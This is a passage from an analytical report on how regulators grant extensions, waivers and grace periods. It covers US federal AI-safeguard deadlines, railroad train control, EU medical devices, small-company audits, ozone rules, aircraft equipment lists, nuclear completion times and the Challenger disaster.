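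By its own account, the Department of Homeland Security did far better. DHS (2024) listed 39 such uses, 29 of them in operation. It said 24 of these 29 already complied, OMB had granted short extensions for the other five, and none needed a waiver. These numbers do not fully match the government-wide ones. If DHS had 39 of the 227 uses and only five of the extensions, all other agencies would have had 201 extensions for 188 uses. The two counts must have followed different rules, so the 91% is only approximate.

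OMB attached conditions to the extensions. It reviewed why the agency was late, its plan for reducing the risks in the meantime, and whether switching the system off would interrupt a critical service. The public inventory showed which systems had extra time. This leeway was well designed, but nine in ten systems received an extension, so the extended date in effect became the deadline.

OMB replaced the rule before the extensions ran out. In April 2025, under President Trump, it issued memorandum M-25-21, which kept many of the same safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The new deadline was 3 April 2026, four months after the last of the old extensions would have ended. The new memorandum provided no extensions. An agency had to comply, stop using the system, run it as a limited pilot or obtain a waiver.

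The waiver still comes from the agency's own chief AI officer, who must determine in writing that a safeguard would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary with the reasons as far as the law allows. These are good conditions, but they don't limit how many times a waiver can be renewed. The same memorandum makes this officer responsible for promoting the use of AI across the agency, which gives the officer a reason to grant waivers.

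### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies barely used the waivers. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and found that the Department of Energy was one of the only ones using a waiver. The waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool probably didn't need a waiver, because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

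Several agencies had complied or said that they had. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every required field for 90 high-impact systems, including tools that help review breast examinations, and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Labor said that it had paused or ended anything below the standard. NASA said that its only high-impact system had proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed that the system had neither a finished monitoring plan nor a completed independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency was still using one system that did not meet every requirement and that it should have switched off under the memorandum.

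Other agencies freed AI systems from the safeguards by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. FedScoop later noted that several agencies had changed their inventories in this way around the deadline. The changes may well have been correct, because the high-impact label applies only to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, and an office assistant's output rarely is. But the same reasoning would have applied a year earlier. Similarly, Anthropic could have changed its insider threat standard earlier, but did so shortly before it had to meet it.

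The full 2025 inventory listed 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent recount, found another 110 systems that agencies had declared not high-impact, even though they fall into categories that OMB presumes are. An agency must document each such decision and publish a summary. This makes reclassification more visible than it would be inside a company, though few people will read all the summaries.

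When FedScoop wrote, the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) had published no update. DHS had seemed exemplary in 2024. By 2026 it was using a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify on people its officers stopped, and outsiders could not tell whether the app met the safeguards. DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, because "people knew this deadline was coming up". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been preparing for similar safeguards since March 2024.

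The evidence is too weak to show that agencies reclassified their systems because OMB had stopped granting extensions, since the definition of the covered systems changed at the same time. Still, agencies don't need OMB's permission to reclassify a system, so anyone who removes one form of leeway should watch for another.

### Waivers for companies

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would also let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules. A company could ask the White House's science office for relief from a regulation that stands in the way of its product. It would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The bill went to the Senate's Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

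A two-year waiver could be a reasonable way to learn whether an old rule suits a new technology, but ten years is hard to defend as an experiment. OpenAI was founded less than ten years before Cruz introduced the bill. A regulator should know whether a rule is necessary well before the fourth renewal, and by then a company that has built its business on the waiver will fight hard to keep it.

| Form of leeway | Who grants it | Maximum length | Published? | Interim safeguard | At expiry |
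|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed start, Colorado | Legislature | About 11 months, including the replacement law's later start | Yes | None | A narrower law applies |
| Delayed start, New York | Legislature and governor | To 1 January 2027 | Yes | None | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Delayed audits, Illinois | Legislature | To 2028 | Yes | None specific to the delay | Audits begin |
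| Grace period, South Korea | Government | "At least" one year, with no fixed end | Yes | None | Fines of up to 30 million won |
| Cure period, Texas | Legislature; the attorney general's notice starts it | 60 days | The law does not require it | None | A civil penalty |
| Cure period, Colorado | Attorney general, if a cure seems possible | 60 days; the provision ends in 2030 | Yearly totals from 2028 | None | The attorney general may sue |
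| Extension, M-24-10 | OMB | One year | Yes, in the inventory | A plan to reduce risks | Comply or stop using the system |
| Waiver, M-25-21 | The agency's own AI officer | No limit, with yearly recertification | A summary with reasons | None required, but a written risk assessment | Comply or stop using the system |
| Waiver, SANDBOX Act (proposed) | White House science office | Two years, renewable to ten | Reports to Congress | A plan to reduce risks | The waived rule applies again |

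## What happened when deadlines in other regulated industries were extended?

Most of the AI deadlines that lawmakers have moved are too recent to show whether companies will meet the new ones. Other industries have longer records. American railroads got up to five extra years to install a safety system and finished two days before the final deadline. Small American companies had the deadline for an audit requirement extended six times and then never had to comply. The other two cases, medical devices in the EU and smog in American cities, are still ongoing.

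### Train control: up to five more years, then completion

On 12 September 2008 the driver of a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, was texting and missed a red signal. His train hit a freight train head-on and 25 people died. Within weeks Congress passed a law that gave railroads until 31 December 2015 to install "positive train control" on main lines that carry regular passenger trains or chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. The system tracks trains by radio and automatically brakes a train that is about to speed, hit another train, enter a work zone or pass through a wrongly set switch.

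The deadline was a compromise. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status Update on Positive Train Control Implementation* (2016), the House had voted for the end of 2014, and the Senate had voted for a narrower requirement due by the end of 2018. An early House bill would have let the Secretary of Transportation grant two-year extensions, but Congress removed that power.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, warned Congress in 2012 that railroads were making too little progress. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2013), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only one of four major freight railroads expected to finish on time. The position was little better in September 2015, when GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) covered 29 railroads. Twenty expected to be one to five years late, three had no estimate,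 five expected to finish their own tracks on time, and one had an exception.

Much of the delay came from the engineering. A railroad had to combine more than 20 major components, many of them first-generation designs, and its system had to work with the trains of every other company that used its track. One large freight railroad had 260 such companies. Only two suppliers made the central servers. A small railroad found thousands of defects when it tested its system. The FRA had 13 technical staff to support the railroads, and a single safety plan could exceed 5,000 pages. Money was also short, especially for commuter lines. The president requested $825 million for train control in the budget for 2016, and Congress provided $25 million.

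GAO's audit suggests that a technical bottleneck held the railroads back, and that they weren't simply waiting for an extension. Of the five railroads that expected to be on time, four had avoided the system that the big freight railroads were installing, whose central server was about a year late. But four of the big freight railroads were developing the standards for that system themselves, so they can't blame the delay entirely on others.

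The major freight railroads also had an effective threat. As the deadline approached, they warned of "crippling disruptions" to the national network if it was not extended, according to Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*. The FRA said it would enforce the deadline, with fines of up to $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track. Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument about banks that fail together applies well here, because nearly every railroad was going to be late. Congress extended the deadline on 29 October 2015, two months before it fell due.

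### What the railroads had to do for the extra time

Congress gave every railroad until the end of 2018, but it attached far more requirements to the new deadline than to the old one. Under the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018), each railroad had 90 days to submit a revised plan stating how much equipment it would install, and how many staff it would train, by the end of each year. The government could fine railroads for missing those yearly totals. Railroads also had to report their progress every year, and the government had to publish the reports within 60 days. The FRA also required quarterly reports and published them.

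A railroad could get up to 24 more months, but only if it had already done most of the work. By the end of 2018 it had to have:

- installed all the equipment in its plan;
- acquired all the radio spectrum it needed;
- trained the staff who would use the system;
- put the system into operation, or into trials on trains in regular service, on most of its required track (smaller and commuter railroads could qualify with one section, or by meeting other criteria that the FRA set);
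- adopted a schedule for finishing as soon as practicable;
- certified in writing that it would meet that schedule.

The FRA had to approve any railroad that met these criteria and could not approve a date after 31 December 2020, so there was little to bargain over. The weakest point was the clause on "other criteria" for smaller railroads, which gave the regulator some discretion in the cases where it was most likely to be sympathetic.

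| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2016 | 20% of freight track segments and 13% of passenger segments complete |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 94% of freight segments and 77% of passenger segments complete |
| 31 December 2018 | 4 of 41 railroads finished; system operating on 71% of required route miles |
| 30 June 2019 | Operating on 87% of required route miles |
| 30 September 2020 | About 223 route miles left |
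| 29 December 2020 | Operating on all 57,536 required route miles |

The figures up to 2018 come from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation* and rest largely on what railroads told the government. The next two rows come from Federal Railroad Administration (2019) testimony to the Senate and a Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announcement of third-quarter results. The last row comes from the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) notice of completion, which also states that the agency had certified every railroad's system.

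The FRA said in 2016 that it viewed the new deadline as the "last possible moment", but 37 of the 41 railroads asked for more time, most of them for the full two years. About nine in ten took the extension, so in practice the deadline was 2020. A similar share of the federal agencies that used AI in 2024 also took an extension. But the railroads that took theirs had met conditions that were hard to fake, because an outsider can easily count radios and route miles. A railroad that has already paid for all its equipment also has little to gain from leaving the work unfinished.

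"All required miles" also describes a smaller network than officials first had in mind. In 2015 GAO put the requirement at roughly 68,000 miles, about 10,000 more than the final figure. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but railroads could have a line excepted if it stopped carrying the poisonous chemicals and met some other conditions, and several had applied. That can be a good way to reduce risk, but it means that a completion rate of 100% doesn't show how much of the network the duty covered. Even before the final count, Sumwalt (2018) told Congress in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* that only 58,000 of the country's 134,000 route miles would have the system.

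### The accidents during the wait

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate railroads. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, testified that by September 2018 it had investigated or was investigating 22 accidents that had happened since the 2008 law and that train control could have prevented. These accidents killed 29 people and injured more than 500. At least 15 of the deaths, more than half, came before the original deadline, in the seven years that Congress first allowed. Eight of those people died in May 2015, when an Amtrak train in Philadelphia took a curve at more than twice the speed limit.

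Three fatal accidents after 2015 bear more directly on the extension:

| Accident | Deaths | Connection with train control |
|---|---|---|
| Panhandle, Texas, June 2016 | 3 | Two freight trains collided head-on; the railroad said it looked like the type of accident the system should prevent |
| DuPont, Washington, December 2017 | 3 | A passenger train entered a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph |
| Cayce, South Carolina, February 2018 | 2 | A passenger train ran through a wrongly set switch while workers upgraded the signals |

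If Congress had kept the old deadline, railroads would still have lacked working equipment on 1 January 2016, so it would be too simple to attribute all eight deaths to the extension. Railroads would have either paid fines and kept running trains, or stopped some trains and moved passengers onto the roads, where travel is more dangerous.

The DuPont derailment is the most instructive of the three. The train derailed on a curve during its first regular run on a rebuilt line, where train control wasn't working yet. The NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019) concluded that a working system would have prevented the accident. But it gave the probable cause as the line owner's failure to protect the curve in some other way until the system was ready, combined with the driver's poor training. The owner had identified the danger of a train speeding there but hadn't dealt with it, and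 nobody had required extra protection for that curve. Congress had set detailed conditions for finishing the installation of train control but had written much less about running trains safely in the meantime.

At Cayce, installing train control created a hazard. Workers had switched off the signals, partly to prepare for the installation, so safety depended on a person setting the switch correctly. The NTSB urged the FRA to order trains to approach switches slowly where signals were off. The FRA instead drafted an advisory that railroads could ignore, and the NTSB classified the response as unacceptable.

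The whole delay was much longer than five years, and for most of it railroads had no deadline. NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that train control could have prevented, and the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* gives the toll as 305 deaths and 6,883 injuries.

### Medical devices: more time for makers that had applied

The EU tightened its rules on medical devices in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone worldwide. Under the new regulation, many devices needed stronger clinical evidence and a new certificate from a "notified body" (an organisation, usually a private company, that a government has authorised to check products). The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU delayed this to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old rules could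 stay on sale until 26 May 2024 at the latest.

The notified bodies couldn't keep up, partly because they needed new authorisation themselves, and many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. When the European Commission proposed an extension in January 2023, it reported that 17,095 old certificates would expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates, and the Commission expected them to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline. Hospitals faced losing devices that had no ready substitute, which made it hard to refuse more time.

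Regulation 2023/607, adopted in March 2023, moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices, including most implants, and to the end of 2028 for the rest. A manufacturer got the extra time only if it had a quality management system that met the new rules and had applied for certification by 26 May 2024. It also needed a signed agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024. The device had to remain safe and keep meeting the old rules, with no significant changes to its design or purpose.

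The deadline for applying was the day the old certificates would have expired. A manufacturer that had not applied by then lost its right to sell that day, as originally scheduled, while one waiting in the queue kept it. This separates companies that caused their own delay from those that the notified bodies were holding up, using a document that an official can check in minutes.

Applications rose to more than 20,000 by late 2024. This isn't clean evidence that the condition worked, since manufacturers would have hurried to apply before May 2024 under the old timetable too. An application can also have little substance. Meeting the condition shows that a company has applied, which is much less than the railroads had to show. Nobody will know until the end of 2028 how many of these devices get their certificates.

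In the meantime, patients receive devices that may never have passed the stricter checks. There is no count of resulting injuries to compare with the rail accidents, and faults in an implant can take years to appear. The ban on significant changes may also lead a manufacturer to put off an improvement, because making it would end the extra time. The AI Act's exemption for older systems creates the same problem, although the extra time for medical devices ends on a fixed date.

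In 2024 the EU gave makers of diagnostic tests, which are covered by a related regulation, a second extension, with similar conditions and final deadlines as late as the end of 2029. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying both regulations, in part by dropping the five-year limit on certificates. A manufacturer that was slow to apply could reasonably hope that the requirements would be easier to meet by the time it had to comply.

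### Audits for small companies: six extensions and an exemption

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls, the routines that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to report on those controls. Larger companies began to comply in late 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave smaller companies, mostly those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, a later start date and then repeatedly postponed it.

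| Decision | Auditor's report first due for financial years ending on or after |
|---|---|
| June 2003 | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 |
| July 2010 (by Congress) | Never |

Each extension had a sensible reason. Larger companies had found the first audits far more expensive than expected, small companies lacked guidance written for them, and the SEC later wanted to finish a study of the costs. But the SEC didn't require companies to do anything to get the extra time, so those that had prepared got as much as those that hadn't. When it granted the sixth extension, the SEC said it would be the last. It granted no more, but nine months later the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted the small companies. The final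 date had passed 36 days earlier, and the first reports were not yet due.

A company that had believed the SEC in October 2009 would have spent money on an audit it didn't need. As in the earlier model of expected extensions, each postponement gave companies another reason to expect the next date to move too. One part of the duty did take effect for small companies. Their managers have had to assess the controls themselves since financial years ending in December 2007, and this requirement remained in force after 2010.

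In a 2010 study in the *Journal of Finance*, the economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below the $75 million line. Those that had to comply with section 404 reported their earnings more cautiously, which was the aim, but the costs of compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall. On that evidence, Congress was right to exempt small companies, but it can be faulted for leaving them uncertain for seven years.

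Later evidence is less favourable. In 2013 GAO found that exempt companies had corrected their published accounts at a higher rate than companies with the audit, although small companies differ from large ones in many other ways. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that exempt companies earned $719 million less because they hadn't fixed weaknesses in their controls. The second estimate depends on identifying weaknesses that companies didn't disclose, so it's much less certain than the first.

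The size limit also changed behaviour. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies near the limit invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and released more bad news, all of which help to keep the value of publicly held shares below $75 million. If a safety rule exempts small developers, those near the size limit will have similar reasons to stay under it, or appear to.

### Ozone: a later deadline with stricter duties

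Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which damages the lungs and worsens asthma. The EPA classifies areas that exceed the limit according to how bad their air is, and areas in worse classes get later deadlines. An area that misses its deadline moves to a worse class, which gives it more time but also more requirements to meet.

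| Class | Years to meet the limit | A plant counts as "major" above (tons a year) | Tons to cut elsewhere for each new ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Moderate | 6 | 100 | 1.15 |
| Serious | 9 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Severe | 15 or 17 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Extreme | 20 | 10 | 1.5 |

Suppose a company wants to build a factory that would emit 30 tons a year of an ozone-forming pollutant. In a Serious area, the factory is below the threshold for a major plant. If the area becomes Severe, the factory counts as major, and the company must install stricter controls and arrange cuts of 39 tons elsewhere. This gives local businesses a reason to care about the deadline before it arrives. The Act also allows a true one-year extension, and then a second, for an area that has carried out its plan and is very close to the ozone limit.

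Dallas–Fort Worth has moved through most of these classifications. EPA classified it as Moderate in 2012 under a limit of 75 parts per billion, with a deadline of 20 July 2018. Its official reading for that deadline was about 79, so EPA moved it to Serious, with a new deadline of July 2021. It then exceeded the limit by about one part per billion, and EPA moved it to Severe, with a deadline of July 2027. A stricter limit from 2015 also applies. In October 2023, Texas asked EPA to move the area to Serious under that limit before it could miss its next deadline. The Act requires EPA to grant such requests, and it did so in June 2024.

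The area has had nine extra years, during which several million people have breathed air with ozone above the limit. Whether this is a failure is debatable. Ozone fell while the region's population grew quickly, and some of the remaining ozone drifts in from elsewhere or comes from vehicles, for which only the federal government or California can set standards. Stricter duties on local factories can't address all of these sources. But the region did not get the same terms twice, which is the main difference from the SEC's extensions.

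The mechanism has two weak points. First, an area moves to the higher class automatically, but only after EPA finds that it missed its date. EPA is supposed to make that finding within six months, but for Dallas it was about seven months late the first time and more than eight months late the second. Second, an area that is already Severe doesn't move up when it misses its date. Instead, its major plants have to pay a yearly fee on emissions above 80% of their earlier level. The fee was set in 1990 at $5,000 a ton and is adjusted for inflation.

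### The presidential exemptions of 2025

For toxic air pollutants such as mercury and ethylene oxide, the same Act instead lets the president exempt a plant from a standard for up to two years if the technology to meet it isn't available and the exemption serves national security. He can renew the exemption for two years at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals.

In March 2025 EPA opened an email address for companies to request exemptions. In April President Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants from limits that EPA had tightened the year before. The limits were to apply from July 2027, 27 months later, and the exemptions last until July 2029. In July 2025 he also granted exemptions to chemical plants, companies that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, and iron ore processors.

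These waivers require much less of a company than reclassification requires of a city. The plants have to keep meeting the older limits, but they don't have to plan for meeting the new ones, make yearly progress or make cuts elsewhere. The proclamations list the exempt plants, but it is harder to tell why each one qualifies. Trump declared that the technology for the coal standards was not commercially available, although EPA had concluded in 2024 that most coal plants already met the tighter limit on soot. Environmental groups sued over the exemptions. In June 2025 EPA proposed to repeal the tighter coal limits, which would leave the exempt plants with no tighter limits to meet when their exemptions end.

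### How the terms differed

| Case | What earned the extra time | What followed another failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train control | Equipment, spectrum, training and trials already in place | Fines, and a last date fixed by law | All required miles finished in December 2020 |
| Medical devices | An application and a signed agreement | Loss of the right to sell | Still running, to the end of 2028 |
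| Small-company audits | Nothing | Another extension | Permanent exemption |
| Ozone, Dallas–Fort Worth | Nothing, but duties became stricter | A higher class, then fees | Two missed dates under the 2008 limit; next due in July 2027 |
| Air-toxics exemptions | A presidential finding | Possible renewal | Still running |

Only one of the four extended duties, the railroads', has ended in full compliance, and it had the most demanding conditions. Those conditions probably helped, since passenger railroads went from 13% of their track segments completed to 77% in the two years before the conditions fell due. But the railroads also had about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans, and their task was finite because a radio stays on its tower once installed. The duties to audit a company's internal controls every year and keep a city's ozone down every summer have no such end point.

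These four cases also can't show how often extensions work, because they were chosen for being well documented and having different terms. Any count would depend on arbitrary choices, since the SEC's six extensions could be one failure or six, and Dallas–Fort Worth is one of many areas with ozone deadlines, some of which met theirs.

The cases are more useful for showing what to ask when a regulator moves a deadline, particularly whether companies must prove they have started work to comply. The railroads and device makers had to prove this, but the small companies that received the SEC's extensions did not. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules doesn't require such proof either.

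## When do other regulators allow operation below the standard?

The railroads and device makers got more time to reach a new standard, but regulators also have to decide what happens when equipment that met the standard breaks. Aviation and nuclear regulators let operators keep operating with some faults for a short time, under conditions set beforehand. In the 1980s, NASA and US savings and loan regulators also tolerated shortfalls. NASA lost a space shuttle and its crew, and the savings and loans needed a bailout of more than $100 billion.

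### Aircraft: a list of what may be broken

Everything installed on an airliner normally has to work before take-off. The main exception is the minimum equipment list (MEL), which names the items that may be broken and the conditions for flying without them. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains the system in *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023).

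A board of FAA specialists writes a master list for each type of aircraft, starting from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own version, which an FAA inspector must approve. The airline's list can be stricter than the master list but not looser. Each item has a repair category.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | The FAA |
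| B | 3 days | The airline once, then the FAA |
| C | 10 days | The airline once, then the FAA |
| D | 120 days | The FAA |

Many items also come with interim safeguards. Mechanics may have to lock a faulty valve shut before the aircraft flies, or the crew may have to avoid icy weather while the de-icing equipment is broken. The European Union's aviation safety agency requires a similar repair category for each item on its master lists (EASA, 2014).

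Suppose a mechanic records on 26 January that an aircraft's distance-measuring equipment, a radio aid to navigation, has failed. The airline's list puts the equipment in category C, which gives the airline ten days to repair it, and allows flights without it below 24,000 feet. The day of discovery doesn't count, so the ten days run from 27 January to the end of 5 February. If a spare part is late, the airline can give itself up to ten more days, to the end of 15 February, but should tell the FAA within 24 hours. After that the aircraft stays on the ground until the airline repairs the equipment or the FAA grants more time, which it does only in rare cases.

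The aircraft can also become unfit to fly before the time runs out. If the crew planned to cruise at 35,000 feet on 28 January, they would breach the altitude condition, and the aircraft would not be legally airworthy on that flight.

An airline approves its own first extension, which is the weakest part of this arrangement. The FAA limits the risk by capping the extension's length, and it can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it. Airlines must also have a supervisor review why each repair is late and when it will be finished, so a deferred fault is hard to forget.

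Following an equipment list can still leave a more serious fault undiscovered. In August 2008, mechanics in Madrid found that a temperature probe on a Spanair jet was overheating on the ground. They switched off its heater, which the list allowed because no icing was forecast. The overheating may have been a symptom of an electrical fault that also disabled the alarm for an unsafe take-off setting. The pilots forgot to extend the flaps, no alarm sounded, and 154 people died in the crash. The FAA warns airlines to consider how several faults might interact, but that is difficult when they know about only one.

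### Nuclear plants: a clock for each safety system

The licence of an American nuclear plant lists the safety systems that must be ready for use and gives a "completion time" for restoring each one if it fails. Under the standard terms, a plant that loses one of its two emergency diesel generators has 72 hours to repair it. If the repair isn't finished by then, the plant must stop the reactor within six more hours. If both generators fail, the plant has two hours to restore one.

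Regulators allow some time before a shutdown because shutting down has its own risks. Operators have to change the state of the whole plant, and the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. Running for two more days with one generator can be safer than shutting down at once.

Engineers originally set many of these times by judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, now also accepts calculations of risk. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) gives guidance on using them to change a completion time. Let *f*₀ be the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core in normal conditions, *f*₁ the frequency with one system out of service, and *t* the length of the outage in days. The added probability of core damage is then

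(*f*₁ − *f*₀) × *t*/365.

Suppose *f*₀ is 2 in 100,000 and *f*₁ is 12 in 100,000. The NRC generally treats an added probability of less than one in a million from a single outage as small.

| Outage | Added probability of core damage | Below one in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.8 in a million | Yes |
| 14 days | 3.8 in a million | No |
| 14 days, with a spare generator on site that cuts *f*₁ to 4.5 in 100,000 | 0.96 in a million | Yes |

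This method is useful because a plant's operator can get more time by making the outage less dangerous, as the third row shows. But a limit on each outage doesn't limit the total risk. Ten three-day outages in a year would add about eight in a million to that year's risk, so the NRC also considers the effect on average yearly risk.

The result is only as accurate as the estimates of *f*₀ and *f*₁. Plants have long records of how often pumps and generators fail, but core damage is too rare for its frequency to be measured directly, so analysts calculate it from chains of smaller failures. Analysts can miss a single cause that disables several systems together, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

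The NRC has also had trouble with a more flexible version, in which plants calculate completion times from the equipment available at that moment. It announced a model for this in March 2012, but suspended its approval of the model in November 2016 after its staff, while reviewing requests from individual plants, found parts that needed more work (*Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505*). The agency finished evaluating a further revision in December 2023, but the industry group behind the scheme then found an error in the proposed licence wording, which it reported in *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (2024).

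### Enforcement discretion in public

Sometimes a repair at a nuclear plant will take slightly longer than the plant's licence allows. If the licence allows 72 hours to repair a generator and the work needs 80, the plant would have to shut down because of the extra eight hours. It can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to enforce the limit, and if the NRC agrees, it issues a notice of enforcement discretion.

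The plant's operator has to ask before the time runs out, usually by telephone, and confirm the request in writing soon afterwards. It must explain what went wrong, why continuing to run is at least as safe as shutting down, and how it will reduce the risk in the meantime, such as by postponing all work on the other generator. The NRC's staff can refuse, and the agency expects them to grant such requests infrequently.

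This is forbearance, so the plant is still in breach of its licence, and the NRC can still penalise it for whatever caused the problem, such as poor maintenance. The NRC also publishes its letter granting the request, so outsiders can see which duty the plant missed, how much extra time it got and why.

### Challenger: a constraint that stopped nothing

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of segments joined end to end. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. The designers expected that hot gas would never touch either ring. On 28 January 1986, a joint leaked and the shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board.

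The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had responded to damaged O-rings by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

| Flight | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | The review before the next flight didn't consider it |
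| February 1984 | Damage to two main rings | NASA accepted up to 0.090 inches, because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches removed |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the main rings of four joints after a cold launch | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup was damaged too | NASA imposed a launch constraint |

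The limit of 0.090 inches was only about 5% below the damage simulated in the test. It was also a prediction of the worst possible damage, so the ring that lost almost twice as much in April 1985 should have cast doubt on the whole analysis. That ring was in a different type of joint from the one that failed on Challenger, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, thought a faulty leak test explained the damage. But Sally Ride, a physicist and astronaut on the Presidential Commission, pointed out to him that the prediction for the other joint should at least have become suspect.

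NASA had also waived its own rule that critical systems must survive a single failure. In December 1982 it accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure, so a single failure could destroy the shuttle. A senior official signed the waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers said its purpose was to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied.

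Under NASA's definition, a launch constraint was supposed to remain until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy imposed this constraint in July 1985, then waived it for six flights in a row while Thiokol worked on a new design. He said a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the review before each flight and checking that the earlier reasoning still held.

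Challenger's last flight went ahead without a recorded waiver. Mulloy and a NASA colleague testified that the constraint still applied and that Mulloy had waived it again. But on 23 January, five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, so the constraint didn't come up at the review before the flight. Thiokol had asked to close the problem in December, although nobody had fixed the joint. The Thiokol engineer who drafted the request told the inquiry that he did so "because I was asked to do it", and said that NASA wanted to clear problems open for more than six months. Mulloy said he had rejected the request and that the entry was a mistake.

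The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported from the inquiry's findings that Jesse Moore, the senior official who chaired the final readiness review, did not know that Mulloy had imposed and waived the constraint. But officials at headquarters knew about the damaged rings, because Thiokol and NASA's project managers had briefed them in August 1985 and recommended that flights continue. The Presidential Commission thought the information in that briefing was enough on its own to require a repair before the next flight.

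### Normalization of deviance and its critics

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a pattern she calls "normalization of deviance". Engineers see something unexpected, analyse it, and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis. Similar damage then looks normal, and only worse damage attracts attention. If the shuttle survives the worse damage, that starts to look normal too.

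The error is to treat a safe flight as stronger evidence than it is. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38% chance of 24 safe launches in a row. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. The damage was also evidence that the joint didn't work as its designers had intended. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Presidential Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette.

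Vaughan also argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Waivers were a formal procedure with paperwork and signatures, and she did not think people used them to evade the rules. Her account differs from the usual view of the inquiry's findings. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, summarises the inquiry as finding that managers knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to tell senior officials.

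Critics think Vaughan's account excuses too much. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that her emphasis on culture left out power. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against it because of the cold, and their own managers overruled them after NASA objected.

The inquiry's documents support part of this criticism, because several engineers never saw the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management of "a catastrophe of the highest order". A colleague, Robert Ebeling, began a report in October with the word "HELP!" and told others working on the seals that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the seals. It seems more accurate to say that the deviance became normal to the people who could approve a launch.

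But Vaughan's idea also explains the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which was fatally damaged by a piece of foam from its fuel tank. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. That disaster is hard to attribute to the managers who approved Challenger's launch.

### Savings and loans: betting with insured money

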